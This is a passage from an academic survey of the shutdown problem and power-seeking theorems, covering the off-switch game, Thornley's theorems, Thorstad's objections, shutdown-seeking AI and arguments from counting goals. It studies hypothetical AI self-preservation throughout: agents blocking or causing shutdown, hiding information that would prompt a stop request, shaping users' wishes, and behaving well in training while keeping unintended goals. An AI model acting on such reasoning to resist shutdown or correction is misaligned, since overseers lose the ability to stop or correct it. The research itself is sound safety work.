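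For example, people may want AI that is cautious in the way Lara Buchak describes, and such an agent can have a reason to avoid information. Take a robot that squares its chances of doing better, as Kate did when she chose a restaurant. It is 90 per cent sure that its action is worth 10 rather than −10, and it can consult a human who is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Acting at once is worth −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2. If the robot asked and the human said "no", the chance that the action is good would fall to about 69 per cent. The robot would then value acting at about −0.4 and stopping at 0, so it would stop. But most of those refusals would be mistakes, and the robot knows this in advance. If it asks, it has a 2 per cent chance of getting −10, a 26 per cent chance of getting 0 and a 72 per cent chance of getting 10. It values this at −10 + 0.98² × 10 + 0.72² × 10, or about 4.8, which is less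 than 6.2, so it acts without asking. A maximiser of expected utility would lose nothing by asking, since it would go ahead whatever the human said.

Developers could avoid building agents that weigh risk this way. Neth accepts that this is reasonable, but points out that many people are cautious and might want AI that acts for them to be cautious too. Even an ordinary maximiser may not be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly, since doing so is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction. If an agent assigns any nonzero probability to such a failure, it will do better to refuse free information in at least one situation.

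Neth's other objection applies even if the robot values information: people's answers can be wrong, because they mishear, lie, and deceive themselves about what they want. In an example adapted from Russell, an assistant called Rob is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. There is a 90 per cent chance that she would like the hotel, and if she would, the booking is worth 45 on average. Deferring to a perfectly reliable answer is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability e, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob does better by booking without asking once e exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

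At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, because it can book the hotel anyway. But it won't let her answer decide whether it books. Rob can therefore value Alice's information without deferring to her, although the original game treats valuing information and deferring alike. A designer might program Rob to assume that people never give misleading answers, but Neth expects that an AI with such a poor model of human psychology would be bad at many of the tasks people want it for.

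Rob may be right to overrule Alice if its initial beliefs are sensible. But the game was supposed to protect us when we can't specify our preferences correctly. If Rob's deference depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, we have to specify the beliefs correctly instead, which is probably just as hard. Soares and colleagues made a related point in 2015. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to be able to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI might try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, yet resist any attempt to stop it from drugging them.

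None of this shows that refusals would be common, and an AI that recognised a risk of disaster would have a strong reason to ask first. Neth replies that a single refusal could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common to assume that refusals will be rare. The most worrying case is an AI that is confident in a drastic plan because it hasn't noticed the plan's flaws. A proof that AI will always defer therefore needs strong assumptions about the AI, which may be false of real systems.

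### Thornley's First Theorem

Soares and colleagues showed that agents that maximise expected utility often have incentives to interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley wanted theorems that also cover other agents and identify exactly which features lead to the problem. Like the coffee robot, the agent can choose Prevent, Leave or Cause. The chance that the button is pressed is f if it chooses Prevent, g if it chooses Leave and h if it chooses Cause, where f < g < h. The First Theorem requires six conditions.

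| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do or get next after each action, and judges the action accordingly |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Other things equal, the agent doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button |
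| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two prospects that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it |
| Transitivity | Preferences line up in order, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one |

The theorem's six conditions do not include completeness or continuity, so it applies to many agents that no utility function can describe. It shows that an agent that meets all six will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the prospect in which no one presses the button, and Cause if it prefers the prospect in which someone does.

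Let U be what the agent expects if the button stays unpressed and P what it expects after a press, and suppose it prefers U to P. The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. The three actions change the chance of a press but nothing that happens afterwards. The U that follows Prevent differs from the U that follows Leave only in the record of what the agent did, and the same is true of P. Since the agent doesn't care about this record, we can treat every U as equally good, and every P.
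2. By Backward Induction, the agent sees Prevent as a lottery with chance f of P and chance 1 − f of U. Leave and Cause are the same lottery with g and h in place of f.
3. Prevent gives the highest chance of U. By Better Chances, the agent prefers it to both Leave and Cause.
4. Thornley assumes that an agent never picks an action if it prefers another available one, so the agent chooses Prevent.

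If the agent prefers P to U, the same argument with the preferences reversed leads to Cause.

### Completeness and patience

An agent could escape the First Theorem by having no preference between U and P, but the Second Theorem shows why such an agent would be hard to build. Suppose an agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and has no preference between X and Y. Completeness rules out gaps in its preferences, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y. It then ranks X and Y the same way against every other option.

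Thornley illustrates this with an AI that discovers facts. It may have a short life or a long one, and in either it may find between 0 and 5 facts. That gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. To be useful, the AI should prefer more facts to fewer, at least between lives of the same length. The long lives then all differ in value, so the AI can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, and can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In each of the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, and by the First Theorem it would interfere with a button that decided between them.

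Interference usually takes effort, which might put the agent off. The Third Theorem suggests that we can't rely on this if the agent is patient. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and compare three possible lives:

- Life A: no facts today, 101 tomorrow, then shutdown.
- Life B: 50 facts today, none tomorrow, then shutdown.
- Life C: 50 facts today, then shutdown before it can do anything tomorrow.

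The agent prefers A to B because it is patient. It is indifferent between B and C because an empty day is worth nothing to it. So it prefers A to C, and would give up 50 facts today to avoid an early shutdown. Thornley infers that it would put as many resources into protecting itself from the button as it needs to find 50 facts.

The general proof requires Completeness, which means the agent must either prefer one of carrying on and shutting down or be indifferent between them. The proof covers any agent that will give up some utility now for a large enough gain later, and will refuse extra utility now if the later loss is too large. If such an agent prefers carrying on, it will sacrifice utility now to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed later. If it prefers shutting down, it will sacrifice utility now to cause the button to be pressed later. If it is indifferent, it will do the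 first in some cases and the second in others. More patient agents will make larger sacrifices.

We could therefore build impatient agents. The coffee robot, for example, had less to gain from blocking the button when its discount factor was lower. But an agent that cares little about the future is not much use for long projects, and even a slightly patient agent is willing to give up something to interfere with the button. Thornley thinks the approach has promise if we can make sure that interfering always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept.

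The theorems give designers a list of conditions to break. Armstrong's correction breaks Option Set Independence. Thornley proposes breaking Completeness by training agents to be neutral about when they shut down (covered in a later section). The most natural idea is to train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley objects that nobody could be sure the agent had learned a general dislike, since it could have learned to avoid only the particular tricks it met in training. Such an agent might still talk people out of pressing the button, get another agent to block it, or build a decoy. The dislike might also be too weak to hold when an unusually good opportunity comes along.

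### What a request changes

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks whether these results support the claim that AI threatens human survival. Skeptics of that claim often say that we could simply switch a dangerous AI off. Thornley's theorems would answer this objection only if they showed that it is hard to build a competent AI that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad doesn't challenge the proofs but thinks they fall well short of showing this.

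Thorstad argues that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that prefers eating foul things on walks to dropping them. Once told to drop them, the dog prefers to do so, and does. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down could likewise change the agent's choice, in two ways.

A request to shut down can give an AI evidence that carrying on is dangerous. Suppose an AI values finishing its project at 10 and a catastrophe at −10,000, and believes that the project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. Carrying on has an expected value of about 9. Then its operators urgently ask it to stop. If they always do this before a catastrophe, and also do it in 1 per cent of harmless cases, the AI's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rises to about 1 in 100. The expected value of carrying on falls to about −90, so the AI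 prefers to shut down. Such an AI can meet all six of Thornley's conditions and still do as its operators ask. By the First Theorem, it would even press the button itself. Thorstad sees nothing wrong with this, and drops the requirement that an AI must never cause its own shutdown.

A request to stop also makes blocking the button an act of disobedience. An AI that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and disobeying, even if the results are the same. It therefore violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and the theorem no longer applies to it.

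Thorstad expects Thornley to reply that we don't know how to make AI that always does what we want. Thorstad answers that an AI could sometimes fail to do what we want without being so indifferent to people that it would ignore an urgent warning about a catastrophe. He compares such an AI to the dog, which doesn't always do what he wants either but "will not eat me."

### A defence of the theorem

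A defender of Thornley can accept all of this about the dog and still answer that the First Theorem also covers agents that have received a request, because it connects preferences to actions whatever the preferences are and whenever the agent has them. A request makes the agent safer only if it changes the agent's preference, and it did so in the example because the AI already counted a catastrophe as a terrible loss. The coffee robot cares only about coffee, so for it a request is mainly evidence that a press is coming. If the request raises the chance of a press from 0.3 to 0.9, and blocking the button still lowers it to 0.1, the robot's gain from blocking rises from 2 to 8.

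Caring about catastrophes may not be enough either. Suppose the AI had been overconfident at the start, putting the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 million. After the same request, it would raise that estimate to about 1 in 100,000, still value carrying on at about 9.9, and dismiss the request as a false alarm. Neth's objection applies here too, because an AI that has overlooked the danger in its plan is the one we most need to stop and also the one most likely to think we are mistaken.

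People also have to make the request. An AI that would obey a command to switch off but would rather not receive one has a reason to hide whatever might prompt it. Thorstad's version of the problem requires that the AI not prevent requests, but respecting requests already made doesn't by itself ensure this. The AI would also need to want people to be well informed.

If a dislike of disobedience keeps the AI safe, Thornley's earlier objection applies, because the dislike may be too narrow or too weak. Thorstad answers that we would need to train this dislike deliberately only if AI were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. But an off switch is for cases in which other precautions have failed, so there can be reason to train the dislike even if AI probably lacks those dispositions.

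This defends Thornley's theorems as a guide for designers, which is how Thornley presents them, but it doesn't defend the forecast that Thorstad attacks. How an AI would respond to an urgent warning depends on what its training has led it to care about and how much it trusts people's judgement, and the theorems cover neither. Thorstad makes a similar objection to theorems on the rewards compatible with an AI's training, which the next section discusses.

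### An AI that wants to be switched off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) drop the requirement that an AI must not try to cause its own shutdown. They propose building AI whose only final goal is to shut down, and putting obstacles in its way that people remove once it has done useful work. In one of their examples, an AI wants to press a shutdown button locked in a safe, and does jobs in exchange for access. If it learns to hack, it can crack the lock and press the button, so a dangerous new ability leads it to turn itself off. The button also works as a tripwire, because pressing it alerts the AI's developers.

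Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and easier to reward in training. It may also be a safer goal than most. An AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might keep making and recounting them forever to be more certain it had succeeded, but an AI with the goal of shutting down can't do anything more once it has shut down.

Soares and colleagues had warned that such an AI would manipulate or threaten people until they switched it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers could make misbehaviour an ineffective way to get shut down, for example by cutting the AI's computing power until it can barely run, without switching it off. If the AI shuts down too soon, they can adjust its surroundings and try again. This depends on the early failures being mild. The AI may also resist attempts to change its goal, since a new goal would make it less likely to shut down,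 and Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may not be corrigible. They add in a footnote that an AI that regarded its copies as part of itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none survived.

### The limits of a single choice

A model of a single choice lets us change one assumption and see how the incentive changes. In the off-switch game, deferring is worth 6 if the human is perfectly informed and 1 if the human decides by tossing a coin. Nothing else differs, so the human's knowledge accounts for the entire gap of 5. This effect would be very hard to isolate in a real system, where training, instructions and the task all affect behaviour.

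But a model of a single choice leaves out what the robot could do beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game, the human is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the human errs 10 per cent of the time, so that deferring is worth 5. The robot could instead disable the switch, consult a source that errs 5 per cent of the time, and act only if the result is favourable. This is worth 5.5. After a favourable result, the robot would be about 97 per cent sure that the action was good, and would have no reason to consult the human, who errs more often than the source. As AI systems get better at gathering information on their own, the game's argument for deference gets weaker.

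The human's preferences are also fixed in the game. Over many conversations, an assistant could influence what its user wants, and Neth worries that it might have an incentive to make the user easier to please. Such an assistant would let the user switch it off at any time, but the user would never want to.

Even the outcome labelled "off" can be hard to define. Soares and colleagues ask what shutdown should mean for an AI that is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping its heavy machinery at once may hurt people nearby, but if it has to take everything down safely first, parts of it will need to keep running for hours or days after someone presses the button.

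All these models describe agents that choose according to their preferences and beliefs. Neth grants for the sake of argument that AI systems are such agents, but notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such a rule of choice. Researchers can test how language models respond to shutdown without settling whether they choose this way. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent at work, lets the agent check that the request is genuine, and observes whether it stops.

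## Theorems that count goals to predict power-seeking

Whether an AI resists being switched off depends on its goals. Nobody knows what goals future AI systems will have, but some researchers think we can predict their behaviour anyway. A robot that is off can't fetch coffee, prove theorems or plant trees, so a robot with any of these goals has a reason to stay on. If nearly every goal gives an agent this reason, we should expect an AI to resist shutdown unless somebody has made sure it won't. Several researchers have tried to prove something like this by counting goals.

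### Useful for most goals, or pursued by most agents?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, known as instrumental convergence, in 2012. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power, which arguably covers most of the others.

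In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that it is one claim that these things would be useful to have and another that it would be rational to pursue them, though Bostrom infers the second from the first. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with many projects, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might well fail.

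Agents can also have more than one goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad says he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone seriously tries to rule the world. Predicting a catastrophe requires a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that many agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

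*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that even the claim about usefulness relies on an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support a dangerous form of convergence.

### Turner's model

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) take a Markov decision process with no specified reward function and ask which behaviour would be best under most possible reward functions.

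Suppose the coffee robot has finished its work. It can either shut down permanently or stay on, which puts it in the kitchen. From there it can move to the hall and back as often as it likes. Each state, including the off state, has a reward that the robot collects at every step it spends there. Earlier we assumed that the robot got nothing after shutdown, but here the reward for being off can take any value.

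A visit distribution records how many steps a policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, shutting down gives 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9 discounted steps in the off state. Going through the kitchen to the hall and staying there gives 0.9 steps in the kitchen and 8.1 in the hall. We multiply each of these numbers by the state's reward and add the results to get the policy's value. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore represents the agent's options there, whatever the rewards are.

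Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well the agent could do from a state s, averaged over reward functions R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control, and the factor in front converts the total to a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The off state then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The kitchen has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, because from there the robot can settle in whichever room has the higher reward.

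These figures depend on which reward functions we consider likely. If we were sure that the robot valued only being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore start with any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, and count across every way of shuffling which states get which rewards. For example, there are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the robot's three states.

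| Off | Kitchen | Hall | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six assignments. Whenever the off state has the highest reward, we can swap its reward with the kitchen's or the hall's, and staying on becomes best. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has two counterparts that favour staying on. This assumes the robot is patient, but if the discount factor is below 0.5, the robot in the fourth row won't accept the kitchen's low reward to reach the hall, and staying on is best in only three assignments.

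The general theorems rely on the same kind of swap. The kitchen's options contain a copy of the off state's, because if we exchange the labels "off" and "kitchen", the only thing the robot can do when off, which is to stay there, becomes one of the things it can do in the kitchen. Turner and colleagues proved that:

- A state whose options contain a copy of another state's has at least as much power under most shuffles.
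- An action that leads to such a set of options is optimal under most shuffles, provided that the agent can't reach the states in question in some other way.

"Most" here means that at least as many shuffles go one way as the other, so a tie counts. Both results hold for every discount factor, but few environments have the exact symmetry they need. A further theorem needs less symmetry but covers only agents that maximise long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to settle in any one state if they could settle in others instead. In Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can die and stay on the "game over" screen, or live and reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour living, even though most are nothing like the game's real score.

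For the same reason, a robot would not idle forever on one particular spot in a room under most reward functions. It might still cross that spot on its way elsewhere, but it can't pass through the off state, so it avoids that state altogether. Few reward functions favour shutdown because it is one state among many and has no exit. What people would think of the robot's behaviour doesn't affect the count.

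The theorems are not true by definition, because an agent's best action can lead to less power. Suppose a longer road leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three final states, and a shorter road leads to a junction from which it can reach only two of them. The junction with three has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But with random rewards, the best final state is one of those two in two thirds of cases, and the agent then does better to take the shorter road.

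Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems are rarely optimal, that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state, and that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjecture that sufficiently patient optimal agents would gather resources, leaving less for others, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

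### From optimal agents to trained ones

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. Their argument needs the agent to be "retargetable", meaning that its choice follows the rewards when we swap them. This is true of any procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, even one that minimizes it. A patient robot that chose to minimize its total reward would also stay on in four of the six cases in the table.

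However, designers don't choose reward functions at random, and an agent may not pursue the reward used to train it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore predicts power-seeking only insofar as trained agents optimise their training reward, and only for most settings of that reward.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training when counting goals. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function. The agent's behaviour in training must be optimal for that goal, but many goals may meet this condition. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on levels with a coin at the far end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit everything the agent did in training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere,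 the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Now suppose the agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and every state it can reach from there is also new. The rewards of new states made no difference to its behaviour in training. So if a goal is compatible with training, any goal we get by swapping the rewards of new states is compatible too.

In this model, unlike Turner's, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 30, and the agent could instead stay in a certain room forever at a reward of 2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 2 × 10 = 20, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, staying is worth 300 and shutdown 2, so the agent carries on. With n such rooms, each goal under which the agent shuts down has n different counterparts under which it carries on. The agent therefore avoids shutdown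 under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, or 90 per cent for nine rooms.

Krakovna and Kramar turn this fraction into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to pick any compatible goal. They call this a simplification and list it among the assumptions they would like future work to relax or test. The others include a high discount factor, rewards that are never negative, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to familiar states.

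### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible. Suppose you come across somebody's unattended pet albino snake, and you have never met one before. You could walk away, steal it, kill it, or use it to frighten children. Although the situation is new to you, your chance of walking away isn't one in four, and adding more wicked options would hardly lower it, because you have learned from other situations that stealing and cruelty are wrong.

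If every goal compatible with an AI's training were equally likely, an AI that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no less likely to steal an albino snake. But current systems learn what things like snakes and theft are and apply this knowledge, imperfectly, to new cases. Thorstad thinks an AI might similarly learn from experience that it should honour shutdown requests, and accepts that it would be safer to include many such requests in training.

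The CoinRun agent supports this objection, although Krakovna and Kramar use it to illustrate their model. If the agent had drawn its goal at random from all the compatible ones, its rewards for states in the new levels would have been arbitrary, and it could have ended up anywhere. Instead it ran to the end of the level, because it had learned something general about levels. It had learned the wrong thing, which is a reason to worry about new situations. But its mistake was systematic, and we couldn't have predicted it by counting reward functions.

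### What randomly chosen desires imply

Gallow grants the assumption of randomness for the sake of argument and asks what follows. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the world might be. We have no reason to expect one world's number to be higher than another's, and learning one number gives us no information about the others. Sia then faces a decision and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

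If Sia has only two acts to choose from, each is equally likely to be the one that better satisfies her desires, even if one would make her rich or keep her alive, because for any desires that favour one act, there are mirror-image desires that favour the other. Specific goals can also make the items on Bostrom's list useless. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has no reason to stop and invent new technology, because that would delay the milk.

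When Sia has more options, Gallow finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that one act leads to a known world, and that each of two others is a coin toss between two further worlds. A coin toss averages two of her random numbers, so its expected utility tends to be closer to the middle. The certain act is more likely to have a very high or very low expected utility, and so is more likely to have the highest of the three. The bias is small. If her desires follow a bell curve, she chooses the certain act about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent.

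Gallow also finds that the agent is biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. The bias towards later choices comes closest to Turner's result, but Gallow distinguishes it from a bias towards survival, resources or power, even if they coincide in some decisions. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources, and concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

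Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has.

### When can we rank options by power?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea but thinks that the existing theorems assume too much. Turner assumes that agents add up discounted rewards. An older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad also examines in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, assumes an agent that moves resources between separate regions under fixed rules. Tarsney assumes only that an agent maximises expected utility, an assumption questioned in an earlier section,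 and that we know nothing about its goals except that it isn't indifferent to everything. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is then as likely as any reshuffling of it, and we can't rule out any assignment in advance.

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes. "Wide" could mean several things, and the prediction depends on which meaning we choose.

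| Position X gives more power than Y if ... | A random agent choosing between X and Y ... |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others | is more likely to choose X |
| X also extends Y's range in every direction | is almost certain to choose X |
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others, after we relabel the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X |
| X extends Y's range in every direction, after we relabel the outcomes | is more likely to choose X |

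The upper two rows partly vindicate Bostrom. If an agent could stay alive, do nothing and get the same outcomes as by dying, then survival only adds to its options. Free information doesn't remove any options, because the agent can ignore it, and resources such as money or computing power may give it more options of nearly every kind. An agent may also be willing to give something up or take a risk to reach a more powerful position, so the results apply to more than choices between equally good options.

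But real choices nearly always close off some options while opening others, and then none of these relations may apply. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions:

- In the veto position, the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three are equally likely.
- In the boost position, the agent picks one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and the other three have a probability of 1/6 each.

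An agent that is easy to please hates one outcome (utility 0) and likes the rest equally (utility 1). Its expected utility is 1 in the veto position and 5/6 in the boost position. An agent that is hard to please likes only one outcome, and its expected utility is 1/3 in the veto position and 1/2 in the boost position. To say which position is more powerful in a sense that predicts behaviour, we would need to know which kind of agent is more common. We can't infer this from the assumption that we know nothing about the agent's goals.

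This problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents of both kinds would want that power unless pursuing it required great sacrifices or they could already expect to do very well without it. Tarsney thinks that convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

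One person's power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's. If friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also try to disempower others, the step that matters most for the argument about catastrophe.

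### Three objections to the theorems

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* accepts Turner's proofs but disputes what follows from them. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Turner's theorems are instead about avoiding shutdown, which bears on whether people could stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them. To connect the two, someone would have to show that avoiding shutdown or keeping options open requires an agent to take control from humans. Killing everyone would remove some options, namely those that involve dealing with people. And an agent that wants to save whales can seek power in Turner's sense just by putting itself in a better position to save them.

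A defender could answer that an agent determined to stay on has a reason to deal somehow with the people who can switch it off. That seems right, but the agent could also stay on by hiding, bargaining or being useful, and the theorems don't show which of these it would choose.

Thorstad's next objection applies the counting method to a case in which Dreamland replaces the off state. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within it but can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states, and the kitchen and hall are the only alternatives, then the highest of ten different rewards falls in Dreamland in eight cases out of ten. By Turner's reasoning, most patient agents would go there and stay, so we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see little difference between counting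 one sheep and counting another, then the number of states in a region is a poor guide to how likely an agent is to want to be there, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown relies on the same kind of count.

This objection seems to me the most damaging of the three because it doesn't depend on any view about how AI will develop. The count changes when we describe the same harmless activity in more detail, even though the agent's behaviour presumably stays the same.

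Finally, Thorstad points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Counting the shuffled versions matters only if the agent could easily have had those values instead. If you value helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the numbers would turn you into a robber, but it doesn't follow that you were lucky to turn out decent. Your upbringing and your ability to learn made the swapped values unlikely. If we added blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of shuffling the values would favour a crime, but your chance of becoming a criminal would stay much the same.

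Thorstad expects capable AI to learn from experience in a similar way. He reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asking whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the right answer, but acting on that answer when doing otherwise would help it reach its goal would be stronger evidence.

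### Turner's doubts, and a defence

Turner has become a critic of this way of thinking. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner already called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties we want from advanced AI. Turner has since said that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* confused an agent's training reward with what the agent wants, and that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment. Turner still likes the mathematics and thinks the later work on retargetable agents is more likely to apply to real agents.

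The best defence of counting treats it as a starting point. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, it would be odd to assume that they are among the minority that favour shutdown. Tarsney adds that exact probabilities hardly matter, because an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Designers who can't tell which goal an agent has learned also may not be able to do much better than chance at excluding dangerous goals.

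*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason why training might not help developers avoid dangerous goals. Suppose an agent has a goal its developers didn't intend, and understands that they will penalise it for misbehaving. It will behave well for as long as it expects those penalties. This earns it high rewards, which reinforce the unintended goal. As in Krakovna and Kramar's model, good behaviour in training then doesn't distinguish safe goals from dangerous ones. But this doesn't make all those goals equally likely, because training might still favour some of them, for example those that are simpler or closer to what people describe in the training data.

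Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues for convergence without counting goals. The argument uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, on which some things are necessary if a given end is to come about. A saw, for example, has to be hard if it is to cut wood. If developers give an AI a long-term task in a particular environment, it likewise needs certain conditions to succeed, such as access to electricity. Fourie infers that we should expect such instrumental goals and manage them, rather than treat them as faults that engineers can eliminate. This argument starts from the tasks people actually give to AI, so it doesn't need a view about all possible goals. Its conclusion is also more modest, since a coffee robot that needs electricity and a working arm doesn't necessarily need to control the power station.

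### What a count tells us about training

Thorstad argues that researchers who predict that AI will seek power should specify which kind of power they mean and explain how pursuing it would lead to catastrophe. He also argues that they should stop trying to derive the prediction from almost no assumptions, because predicting how a particular agent will behave requires assumptions about how it is built, how well it learns, and what it encounters in training. Gallow likewise thinks that the dangers of AI are hard to identify through reasoning alone and calls for more careful empirical work.

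The coffee robot example shows how much such assumptions matter. Two of the robot's six reward assignments favour shutdown, so the probability of getting one of those two is one third if all six are equally likely. If training makes each of the two ten times as likely as each of the others, the probability rises to 20/24, or about 83 per cent, although the count is unchanged. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice.

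A count can still indicate how strongly training must favour some assignments over others. To make shutdown 99 per cent likely, training would have to make each of the two favourable assignments 198 times as likely as each of the others. With 1,000 places to go instead of two, the figure would be 99,000. This would be a serious problem if an AI had to learn a separate value for every state. But if it can learn a general rule, such as obeying shutdown requests, the number of alternatives hardly matters. The CoinRun agent learned a general rule, but the wrong one, so developers need to find out which rule an agent has learned as well as whether it has learned one.

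## Mathematical definitions of agency and how they are tested against behaviour

The CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin, so we described its goal as reaching the end. But nobody wrote that goal into the agent, which is a neural network that turns pictures of a game into moves. The goal may be a fact about the network or just a useful way for us to describe it, and the answer affects how researchers should look for goals. They will have to examine a system's internals if goals are facts about those internals, but observing the system may be enough if a goal is a description that helps to predict behaviour. Several researchers have proposed exact definitions of agents and goals. A thermostat is a good test of these definitions because people disagree about whether it has a goal.

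### The intentional stance and its rivals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then looking for a good move. He called this the intentional stance. We could instead work out what every transistor in the computer will do, or study the program's code, but both would take far too long. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take Dennett to mean that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

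Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise Dennett's view more strongly, as denying any observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. But Dennett thought it was an objective matter whether the strategy of treating a system as having goals works. Someone who refuses to think of a chess program as trying to win will miss a real pattern in its moves.

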